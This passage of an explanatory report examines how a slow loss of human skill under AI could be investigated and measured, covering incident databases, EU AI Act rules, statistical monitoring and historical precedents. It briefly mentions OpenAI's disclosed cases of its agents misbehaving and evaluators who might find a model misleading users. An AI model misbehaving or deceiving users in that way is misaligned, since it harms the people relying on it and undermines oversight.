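The AIID's founders modeled it on aviation's databases, but it depends mostly on journalists, whereas aviation's records are based on the work of professional investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the AIID's 962 incidents and found that few developers or users of the AI systems had publicly explained what went wrong. Since the database's editors began recording such responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one. Knowing which company was responsible did not reliably lead to more accountability.

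Where the AI Act does require an investigation, Article 73 requires the provider to carry it out without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This protects the evidence, but the first explanation still comes from the company with the most to lose from it. A company examining its own product is also more likely to find a fault in the software than a change in the skills of the customer's staff.

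The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its data and appoint outside experts. It can also impose fines, whereas the NTSB can only make recommendations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office will receive reports of serious incidents.

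But the AI Office is a regulator looking for breaches of the law, and a company whose reliable product leaves its customers less capable has probably not committed one. Under the closest rule, companies that provide or use AI must support their staff's "AI literacy". The amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy, and the duty concerns people's ability to work with AI, not their ability to work without it.

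Developers publish some cases voluntarily. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. These accounts are useful because outsiders could hardly have reconstructed the events, but the company decides what to look for and what to release.

In autumn 2026, two developers also gave outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

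This is a gain in independence, but it depends on the companies' consent, whereas aviation investigators have a legal right to examine a wreck without the airline's consent. The embedded evaluators also study models and the companies' safeguards, so one inside Anthropic could discover that a model was misleading its users but could not tell whether a hospital's doctors could still read a scan without the model's help.

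Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that rules built around individual models or systems are likely to miss risks that arise when people use them. The paper is about AI agents, but the point applies even more clearly to lost skill, because people may lose skill even if the AI system they use never changes.

### Proposals for an AI accident board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Independent reviewers would examine plans for important systems, monitor the systems in use and analyse failures afterwards. Failure analysis can begin only after a failure, but continuous monitoring could pick up a gradual trend. The board would notice lost skill only if it also monitored how well people perform without the algorithm.

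A more recent proposal, by Dixon and Frase for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would require companies to report all incidents, however minor, as well as near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could help with gradual harms, since problems that look insignificant one at a time can prove severe when added up. In the hospital network, a near miss might be a growth that one doctor overlooked and a colleague caught. An individual mistake would still trigger each report, but an analyst who pooled the reports might find a trend. The drawback is the volume of reports, a problem that had already overwhelmed the French aviation regulator.

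Jiao and colleagues propose mandatory reports with standard details about the children involved, which authorities could add to the EU's or the OECD's existing framework. They describe the EU's reporting duty as one companies already have, but it has been postponed, so such reports are unlikely to arrive in any number before December 2027. Their proposal also relies on an incident to prompt each report, so it would do little about the slow harms that they say the records miss.

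One aim of the EU's reporting system is early warning of "potentially harmful patterns", according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). But authorities would have to find those patterns in reports of serious incidents, which exclude near misses and most gradual harm. A separate part of the AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring their high-risk systems after sale. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to analyse the results. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027, and could use it to suggest that providers ask customers how their staff perform without the AI.

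Of these proposals, only the one by Mengesha and colleagues starts with a trend. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. She then estimates separately whether exposure and the harm per exposure are rising. In the hospital network, exposure might fall because the AI became more reliable and fewer patients were examined without it, while each of those patients faced a greater risk of a missed growth. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "concentrating" and recommend protecting the people still exposed and investigating why the harm is getting worse.

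That is close to what investigating a slow loss of skill requires, but Mengesha and colleagues have designed a method of analysis, not an institution, so nobody has the right to demand the hospital's records or the duty to act on them. The method also needs a harm that someone can count, and analysts must classify a case as undecided when the evidence is too weak.

A legislature could require an accident board to open an inquiry whenever workers' performance without AI in an essential job fell by a set amount over a set number of years. The fall would not by itself prove that AI was responsible, since harder cases or staff shortages could produce the same figures. Aviation offers a partial precedent, because the NTSB can study recurring safety problems as well as investigate single accidents. The board would also need to address its recommendations to hospitals, schools and employers, because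 an AI company cannot make its customers' staff practice their skills.

### The case for using existing bodies

A new board may be unnecessary. Health authorities already oversee hospitals, and many can ask for their records. Education ministries and examination boards test what students can do, and labour authorities and professional bodies set standards for many occupations. These institutions know what competent work looks like in their fields. A national AI board would have to learn this for medicine, accounting, teaching and every other kind of work that people hand to AI.

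When a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time, transport authorities investigated and published their findings because the crash was a transport accident. Richards and colleagues describe how a researcher, Carl Macrae, used public reports on the crash to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. They note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have no such investigation behind them. This crash was investigated in depth because the authorities already had the staff and legal power to investigate crashes, and they needed no special law on AI.

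These bodies also weaken premise 4, the claim that diffuse erosion has no counterpart to aviation's investigators. A health authority that learned of the hospital's falling detection rate could often investigate it, whether or not it met a definition of an AI incident. But having the power to investigate doesn't oblige an authority to use it. The FAA had ample authority over pilot training during the years when it did not know how much pilots were flying by hand.

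A ministry that has promoted AI to cut waiting lists or costs may also be reluctant to find that AI has weakened the workforce. And each body sees only its own field, so a health authority, an examination board and an accounting regulator could each dismiss a small decline in skill without learning that the others had seen one too. A small central office could help with both problems if it could compare results across fields and require a public reply when it asked for an investigation.

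Such an office would still need separate figures for examinations done without the AI. Most inspectors judge a hospital by its ordinary results, and in this example 19 out of 20 examinations use the AI. If the detection rate with the AI stayed at 30% while the rate without it fell from 30% to 25% over five years, the network's overall rate would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point.

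## How a slow decline could be measured

The hospital network could at least separate out the 1,000 examinations that its doctors performed without AI. In many workplaces, staff use AI on every case, so to measure their unaided skill, somebody would have to arrange for them to work without it or wait for it to fail.

### Ways to observe people working without AI

The most direct way to measure a slow decline is to repeat a test. Once a year, a hospital could show its doctors recorded examinations with the AI off and count how many growths they find. This takes staff time, and the recordings have to stay equally difficult without becoming familiar. People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. They may prepare, as pilots can for an announced simulator exercise, or make little effort if nothing depends on the result.

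Testing also provides practice, so people who take frequent tests may keep more skill than the colleagues they are supposed to represent. The tests would then understate the decline among those colleagues, though the people tested would benefit. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports a simulation in which a requirement to do 20% of tasks without AI left skill at 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.159 without the requirement. No real workers took part, so these figures show only what the model's equations imply.

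A hospital could also ask the doctor to record her own findings before she sees the AI's. Every case then yields a measurement, and no patient loses the benefit of the AI. But this slows the work, and a doctor who knows the AI will read the case after her may search less carefully than she would alone.

None of this shows whether AI caused a decline. To find out, an organisation needs to compare a group that uses AI with one that doesn't, and give both the same test without AI. If it assigns people at random, a staff shortage or a run of harder cases should affect both groups alike. The group without AI would forgo any benefits it offers, for years if the decline is slow, and in medicine that could mean missed disease. People in that group may also use AI on their own phones, which would make the groups more alike and the AI look less harmful than it is. Relying on volunteers would be easier,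 but people who volunteer to work without AI probably care more than most about keeping their skills.

Staggered introduction is cheaper. An employer that cannot equip every office at once can choose the order at random and compare offices that have the AI with those still waiting. But the comparison ends when the last office gets the AI, perhaps after a few months, and the loss of skill may take years to appear. The offices with the AI must also switch it off for the test, or the comparison will measure only what people and AI achieve together.

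Researchers do not need to arrange an outage, and staff have no time to prepare for it. But the customer-support study found signs that chats during outages differed from ordinary ones. Staff elsewhere may also put off difficult cases until the system returns, which would make them look more capable than they are. An organisation could instead switch the AI off on randomly chosen days. That would solve the problem of unusual days, but the organisation would be responsible for any harm the AI would have prevented.

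### How many cases it takes

Detection rates move up and down by chance even when nobody's skill changes. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each of two periods, *n*, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the true rates before and after. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the study will wrongly report a change one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study will detect a real fall of the assumed size four times out of five.

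For a fall as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820

For a fall of one point, from 28.4% to 27.4%, it gives

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.199) / 0.01² ≈ 31,500

The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a fall one-sixth the size takes nearly 40 times as many cases. The Polish team had 795 procedures on one side of its comparison and 648 on the other, fewer than the formula requires even for the fall the team reported and far too few for a small one. The hospital network, with 1,000 unassisted examinations a year, would need more than 31 years of examinations on each side to detect a fall of one percentage point. An office that handles 100 cases a day would need an outage of more than eight days to collect even 820 cases.

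A comparison group makes the study larger still, because the analyst has to compare two changes instead of two rates. Suppose the rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% among doctors who use AI and stays at 28.4% among those who do not. Detecting that difference takes about 1,700 cases per group in each period, or 6,800 altogether. That is about four times the 1,640 needed for a simple before-and-after study, which can show that skill has fallen but not whether AI is responsible.

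The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but one doctor's cases tend to resemble each other. If a few doctors have a bad year for personal reasons, adding thousands more of their cases will not correct the resulting error. A study needs many doctors as well as many patients, so national records suit it better than those of a single hospital.

### A running total of small shortfalls

A before-and-after study gives no answer until the second period ends. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, gives one continuously. It adds up small shortfalls that would mean little separately. To watch for a fall, an analyst updates a running total, *C*, after each new result:

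Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (μ₀ − Xₙ) − k)

The total starts at zero. The shortfall is the difference between the baseline, *μ₀*, and the latest result, *Xₙ*. Subtracting an allowance, *k*, each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. The chart signals when the total exceeds an alarm level, *h*.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the same rule for detecting a rise and recommends an allowance of half the change one wants to detect. The total never goes below zero, so several good years cannot offset a later decline.

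Suppose the hospital network checks its 250 unassisted examinations every quarter. The baseline rate is 30%, and the quarterly rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The network wants to detect a drop of 3 points, so it sets the allowance at 1.5 points and the alarm level at 9.

| Quarter | Detection rate | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
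| 1 | 31% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 29% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 26% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 28% | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 25% | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 26% | 2.5 | 10.0 (alarm) |

No quarter was as much as two standard deviations below the baseline, so an inspector who looked at each one separately would probably have dismissed them all.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real drop. The table gives approximate averages for a chart like this one, with an allowance of half a standard deviation.

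| Alarm level | Quarters between false alarms | Quarters to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 118 | 6 |
| 12 points | 336 | 8 |
| 15 points | 930 | 10 |

At one false alarm per 118 quarters, or about 29 years, a health ministry that ran the chart in 1,000 hospitals would get eight or nine false alarms every quarter. Raising the level to 15 points would cut that to about one but delay the detection of a real drop by a year. These figures are averages, and simulations by the software company SigmaXL show that the wait for an alarm varies widely.

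Some doctors already use such charts to track their own work, and can update them after every patient. In an example from *CUSUM*, a medical paper on early feedback, a procedure should succeed nine times out of ten, so each failure adds 0.9 to the total and each success subtracts 0.1. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* describes charts that tracked senior physicians collecting eggs for fertility treatment, with a 1.7% chance of wrongly judging a physician inadequate. So it is practical to monitor experienced professionals continuously, at least where every procedure has a countable result.

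Whether a chart raises an alarm depends on its design. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, a conventional CUSUM chart of one surgeon's operating times gave no alarm, while a modified version gave four between the 52nd and 134th procedures. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* warns that only an investigation can establish the cause of an alarm, and advises checking the data for errors first. It applied the technique to hospital records of newborn babies in poor condition and found 27 cases in a year, ten more than expected.

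### How a moving baseline hides the decline

The CUSUM chart works best for a sudden drop that persists. It is slower to detect a steady decline, as in the hospital network, where the unassisted detection rate falls by one point a year, or 0.25 points a quarter. The shortfall first exceeds the allowance in the seventh quarter. Without random variation, the alarm sounds in the 15th quarter, nearly four years after the decline began, when the rate is about 26%. Random dips would tend to trigger it sooner.

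Now suppose that every January the network replaces its baseline with the previous year's average. The shortfalls in the four quarters of each year are then about 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 points. All are smaller than the allowance of 1.5, so the running total stays at zero except by chance. The rate could fall from 30% to 20% over ten years, and any alarm would be due to chance.

Comparing each year only with the one before has the same weakness. With 1,000 examinations a year, a test at the 5% level has about a 7% chance of detecting each one-point fall. Comparing the starting year with the fifth year of decline gives a 71% chance of detecting the whole five-point fall, and fitting a line through all six years raises that chance to about 84%. These improvements require no extra examinations, only that the analyst keep using the older figures.

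Managers often have good reasons to update a baseline, such as new equipment or sicker patients. They can do so safely if they also keep the original baseline and explain the gap between the two. An exam that always passes the top 70% of candidates has no fixed baseline, because the pass rate stays the same however much the candidates' ability falls.

Never-skilling resets the baseline unintentionally, because a trainee who has always worked with AI has no score from before she used it. Her hospital would instead have to compare her with earlier trainees at the same stage, which it can do only if it tested them and kept the results.

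### Detecting harm from pooled reports

If an employer will not run tests, the people affected might supply the evidence. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses individuals' reports of their own experiences to find groups that a particular system harms more than other groups.

The analyst needs to know what share of the system's users belongs to each group. If a group makes up 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. It may suffer more harm, or it may just report harm more readily. Let *β* be the factor by which the group is overrepresented, and suppose that it files at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average. Then

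relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If *b* is 1.25, the group in the example suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The analyst repeats the test as each report arrives, with a threshold strict enough to allow for checking many groups many times.

Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The first group the method flagged was men aged 18 to 29, who later studies confirmed were at higher risk. It needed between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how overrepresented a group had to be. It would have flagged these men between late February and late April 2021, although the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis.

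For mortgages, the researchers had real lending decisions from 2019 but no reports, so they simulated who would complain. At its most sensitive setting, their preferred test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to identify a group. People in the groups it identified first were refused loans despite healthy debt levels about 1.7 times as often as the average applicant. When the test required a group to be more overrepresented in the reports, it needed thousands of them. When the simulated complaints came mostly from people with the worst finances, one of the faster tests sometimes identified groups that had been harmed little more than average.

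The method would work less well for lost skill, because people report harm only if they notice it, and both the Turkish students and the American pilots misjudged their own ability. If junior accountants lose twice as much skill as average but are half as likely to notice, their share of the reports will match their share of the workforce, and the test will not detect their greater loss. Dai and colleagues leave open how people would use a reporting system in practice.

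Even with perfect reporting, the method would not detect a decline in skill that affected everyone at the same rate, because it compares groups with each other and no group would be overrepresented. The number of reports would rise, but it would also rise if more people used AI or if newspapers publicised the issue. Mengesha and colleagues say that when harms are too diffuse or private to report, analysts need surveys of how common they are and data from the companies that run the systems.

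Reports from people who receive the work would be more useful. AccComp's clients noticed errors that its accountants had missed. A regulator could check whether the firms that had used AI the longest received more than their share of complaints. But while the AI was working well, it would prevent most of the errors clients might complain about, so complaints would be most informative after an outage.

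### What the PISA tests can explain

The largest repeated test of young people's skills is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD runs for 15-year-olds. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD (2026). Average scores in mathematics and reading across OECD member countries were the lowest ever recorded.

Most of the fall in mathematics scores came before chatbots were in wide use, so chatbots could explain at most the later part. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* tracks 23 member countries since 2003 and finds that their scores stayed close to the 2003 level until 2018, then dropped sharply. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that the wider OECD average fell 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and another 9 between 2022 and 2025. Students typically gain about 20 points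 in a year of schooling, though this varies by country.

Park and colleagues blame digital technology more broadly. They describe a decline from 500 points in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, and fit it to the spread of smartphones and mobile internet. Their figures conflict with the OECD's series for a fixed set of countries, probably because the OECD admitted new members with lower scores during those years. Part of the decline may therefore come from the change in which countries were counted.

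Their stronger evidence comes from 15 countries, where scores fell more steeply in places with more internet use. They argue that any other cause would have to follow the same pattern, but concede that their data cannot prove causation. The newest round of results gives a reason to doubt that internet use is the cause. Over the decade to 2025, mathematics scores trended down by 45 points in Finland and 54 in Norway, but barely changed in Korea, Japan and Singapore, where internet use is also very high. Schools and families seem able to change the result a great deal, whatever technology does to learning.

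The OECD discusses causes mainly for reading, though it thinks common factors affect all three subjects. Its checks suggest the decline is not an artefact of the test. But in most countries, students said they put less effort into the 2025 test than earlier students had reported, and the share who answered simple reading items quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11%. Teachers reported spending 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. Frequent absence among younger pupils also increased after the pandemic.

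School closures alone do not explain the differences between countries. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by about 21 points in Sweden, which had no closures during the peak period in 2020, but did not change significantly in Costa Rica, which had about 20 weeks of closures.

The newest results contain a possible sign of harm from AI. Students who said they used it to draft text for writing assignments scored lower than those who said they did not. But weaker students may be more likely to ask AI for a draft, and one round of testing cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Average science scores also held steady between 2022 and 2025 while reading and mathematics fell, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of ability caused by AI.

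PISA can detect a decline that no teacher could see from one classroom, but it cannot establish the cause without something like a comparison group. Education ministries could create one by introducing AI in different schools at randomly chosen dates and testing all students without AI. K-12 Dive reports that PISA is moving from a three-year to a four-year cycle, so it will detect a decline more slowly.

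### Tracking the skills of adults and professionals

The OECD also tests adults through its Survey of Adult Skills, which measures literacy, numeracy and problem-solving among people aged 16 to 65. The first two rounds began in 2011 and 2022. The second can serve as a rough baseline because it began before most adults used AI at work. But the rounds are about a decade apart, which is a long time given how fast AI is changing. The survey also tests general abilities, so it could not show that accountants had forgotten how to calculate depreciation.

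For professional skills, the charts some hospitals keep of their doctors' results are closer to what is needed. They include results with whatever equipment the doctor used, so a hospital would have to note whether the AI was on and chart the unassisted cases separately. Professions that require members to renew their qualifications could add a section taken without AI to the exam and repeat some confidential questions each year. This would give a professional body a fixed baseline for all its members, including those whose employers would never agree to switch the AI off.

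## Whether societies correct slow harms without a disaster

Even if a professional body tested its members without AI every year and documented a decline in their skill, everyone with the power to respond could ignore it. Many political scientists who study why governments act on some problems and neglect others think sudden disasters play a large part. If they are right, skill loss is less likely to be corrected, because it may never cause a disaster. But governments also acted on smoking and leaded petrol, which did most of their damage so slowly that researchers had to find it in statistics.

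### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. He argued that officials may learn of a problem from statistics or the results of existing programmes, but often need a push, such as a crisis, before they act. Thomas Birkland considered the idea too broad and narrowed it so that researchers could test it.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The loss of flight 447 meets all these conditions. The decline in the imaginary hospital network also harms patients, but it is slow and the public doesn't know about it.

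In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict whether a disaster will change anything, and many do not. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get intense attention but seldom change policy, partly because the opposing sides fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan suggesting that a single disaster is rarely enough and change tends to follow repeated experience of the same problem. The American rule on stall training fits this pattern, since the FAA cited 11 accidents to justify it.

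Even a new law does not prove that anyone learned a lesson. In many laws passed after disasters, legislators put more money into existing programmes without asking whether those programmes work. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19. These laws funded economic relief, testing and care, and loosened the rules of some programmes, but DeLeo and colleagues found that none aimed to prevent another pandemic. They were writing during the crisis, so their count leaves out any later reforms.

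They also found that gradual changes in statistics can influence a legislature. They compared quarterly case counts for several new diseases from 1995 to 2020 with how often members of Congress mentioned those diseases. An increase of only about eight human cases of avian influenza was associated with roughly a third more mentions. The United States revised how it organised for health emergencies and its liability rules for vaccines before avian influenza had caused a pandemic.

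Governments acted on avian influenza without waiting for a disaster, but that threat was easier to recognise than skill loss. Health agencies were already counting cases, and the danger of an influenza pandemic was well known. Few organisations measure how well people work without AI, and no famous catastrophe shows how a society would fare without the skills that AI may erode.

Blame also makes slow harms harder to correct. After a sudden event, the people responsible for safety can say that nobody could have foreseen it, which makes it easier for them to support change. But a minister who announces that doctors have been losing skill for eight years risks being asked why the ministry did not act sooner.

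### Problems that grow in plain view

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call a threat of this kind a "creeping crisis". It endangers something a society values or depends on, it develops over a long period, and smaller events give warning of it. Attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it. Their examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change, migration to Europe before 2015 and the early spread of COVID-19.

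Several of their cases drew a serious response only after a striking event. American politicians avoided talking about AIDS for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Experts in the Netherlands had long warned about organised crime, but politicians made it a priority after gunmen killed a lawyer outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. A slow harm can therefore acquire a focal event that is only a tiny part of it. Skill loss might do so if a well-known person died because a hospital's staff could not cope during an outage.

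Boin and colleagues give several reasons why a society may fail to address a creeping crisis. If nobody measures a problem, policymakers do not recognise it as one. They may also avoid a problem that has no known solution, or deal with a symptom and lose interest in the cause, as AccComp nearly did.

Their most relevant reason is dependence. People may understand that cheap antibiotics or petrol cars cause harm and still accept the harm because they rely on these products. AI creates a stronger conflict of interest of the same kind, because the more skill people lose, the more they need the AI and the worse off they would be if they used it less.

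The paper proposes a definition of creeping crises and questions for research, but does not test how often slow harms go uncorrected. Its cases cannot be used to measure this, because a threat counts as a creeping crisis only if the authorities have failed to address it properly. That excludes any slow harm that officials noticed early and fixed. Smoking and leaded petrol are a better test because researchers can follow both from the first evidence to the eventual response.

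### How statisticians exposed smoking

Lung cancer was once rare. Deaths from it in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and doctors disagreed about why. Some blamed car exhaust or tarred roads, and others thought doctors had simply become better at diagnosing it.

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) reports Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's interviews with patients in London hospitals. Two of 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. No doctor could have seen this difference in her own patients, since nearly every man in both groups smoked. Doll and Hill then asked British doctors about their own smoking and recorded who died and of what, which answered the objection that sick people might misremember their habits.

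In January 1954 the tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 American newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for research. They disputed the link for decades, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public. Many smokers, including many doctors, also had a personal reason to doubt the findings.

The US Surgeon General's committee concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Officials released the report on a Saturday to get wide coverage in the Sunday papers and avoid disrupting the stock market. The release turned fourteen years of accumulating statistics into a single news event. Warnings appeared on cigarette packets in 1966, and cigarette advertising left American television and radio in 1971. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022.

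Society corrected the harm from smoking without a disaster, but only in part and after many deaths. More than two decades passed between strong evidence of the harm and the end of broadcast cigarette advertising, and smoking still kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

### How a disaster taught the wrong lesson about lead

Leaded petrol did have an early disaster. General Motors had found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and American garages began selling petrol containing it in 1923. In October 1924, five workers who handled the concentrated compound at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, some after violent delirium. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales while the Surgeon General appointed a committee.

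The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, provided that companies handled the compound safely. It warned that the hazard might grow if use became widespread, and recommended further study. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

The deaths had drawn attention to factory workers who inhaled a large dose, and the response dealt with that danger. The much larger harm came from small doses that millions of people breathed for years. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in 1925 that this poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use, and large numbers of cars would depend on it, before the public and the government recognised the danger.

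Serious action against leaded petrol began largely as a result of efforts to reduce smog, rather than concern about poisoning. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year, and petrol stations had to offer unleaded fuel because lead ruins converters. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol on health grounds, and defended the order in court against makers of lead additives.

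The evidence became much stronger once lead use began to fall. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest and colleagues, 1983) reported that the average lead level in Americans' blood had dropped by 37% in four years, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. Needleman and colleagues had found in 1979 that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on an intelligence test. The agency cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, which was 71 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

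Lead is the closer of the two precedents to skill loss, because part of its harm was a small loss of mental ability across a whole population. A parent cannot tell that a child would have scored four points higher without lead, just as a patient cannot tell that her doctor would have found a growth before losing some skill. Researchers eventually detected the harm from lead, but only after children had breathed the fumes for most of a century.

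### What skill loss lacks, and one advantage it has

| | Smoking | Leaded petrol | Skill loss under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already on record | Deaths from lung cancer | Poisoned workers, but not the wider harm | Results without AI in a few fields |
| Measure of exposure | Cigarettes a day | Lead in blood or teeth | Hours of use, a poor guide to how much of the work a person still does |
| People to compare | Non-smokers | People with less lead in their bodies | People without AI, who are becoming scarce |
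| Remedy | Stop smoking | Sell a different fuel | Keep practising, at some cost in time and output |

The deaths mattered for politics as well as for research, because a government can defend a tax or a ban by pointing to the lives it will save. It would struggle to put a value on an accountant's understanding of depreciation.

Arguments about lead were also easier to settle because lead can be measured and has no benefit inside the body. Researchers only had to ask how much damage a given dose does. The studies of customer support agents and of Turkish students suggest that AI assistance can teach one person and deskill another. Because the evidence is mixed, a company that wanted to resist regulation could raise doubts about the harm while citing the research accurately.

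Skill loss from AI is also harder to remedy than leaded petrol was. Once refineries could make unleaded petrol, drivers gave up very little by switching. Nobody has an AI that does all the work and leaves the user's skill intact, though an assistant that gives hints comes closer than one that gives answers.

Skill loss can at least be detected faster than the harm from smoking. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, so even a perfect study begun in 1920 would have needed many years. A researcher can switch off an AI system and test its users the same day. If the world is slow to establish whether AI erodes a particular skill, it will probably be because too few tests were run.

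Germany's reaction to the first PISA results shows that poor test scores can provoke a response even when nobody has died. In December 2001 Germans learned that their 15-year-olds had scored 484 in reading, well below the OECD average. Newspapers wrote of a "PISA shock". The education ministers of the German states agreed on national standards, and the federal government paid for more all-day schools. By 2012 the reading score had reached 508, although the timing alone does not prove that the reforms raised it.

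Like the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the international ranking made a slow problem news. But Germany's score had fallen back to 480 by 2022. Germans could tell that their students were behind only by comparing them with students in other countries, so a ranking would not reveal a loss that affected every country equally.

### Two accounts of how AI harm might build up

These precedents apply only if a government still wants its people to be capable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question how long that will last. They argue that people keep economies and governments working in their interest deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also do this without trying, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

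In this account, states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed an educated workforce and a willing army. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, a state has less reason to educate its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is a counterexample, a democracy with large oil revenues and well-funded schools. Its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry, so a society that has strong institutions before AI takes over much of the work may also do better.

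The decline in human skill could begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If companies and students expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It would produce never-skilling even if the expectation about AI turned out to be wrong.

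Their argument needs adjusting before it applies to skill loss, because the relevant skills are ones people still need but rarely miss from day to day. Employers feel pressure to preserve a skill when they notice that they need it, and they can stop noticing long before the need disappears. Airlines always needed pilots who could fly by hand, yet some airlines discouraged them from practising.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis with a different outcome, in which many moderate harms from AI weaken a society until an event it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. She draws on the study of complex systems, where a small failure can spread through connected parts, as when the loss of one power station overloads others.

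She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 that combines manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Deskilling is not its focus, but lost skill would fit the mechanism well. An AI outage causes some delays at a hospital whose doctors can work without AI, but becomes an emergency if they cannot. The emergency spreads if neighbouring hospitals are just as dependent on AI and cannot take the patients.

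On this view a disaster would still come, but late, which is little comfort. Investigating an air crash is useful because thousands of similar aircraft are still flying and their pilots can learn from it. If an outage disabled every hospital in a country at once, the event that revealed the weakness would also do the damage. A smaller failure, limited to one region or one supplier, would be far better to learn from, because unaffected hospitals could help treat patients and retrain staff.

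Neither paper measures how far these processes have gone. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and historical parallels, and Kasirzadeh uses her scenario as a thought experiment, so neither account can give a probability or a date.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show a society heading for catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and omit feedback that slows or reverses it. People have organised when technology threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

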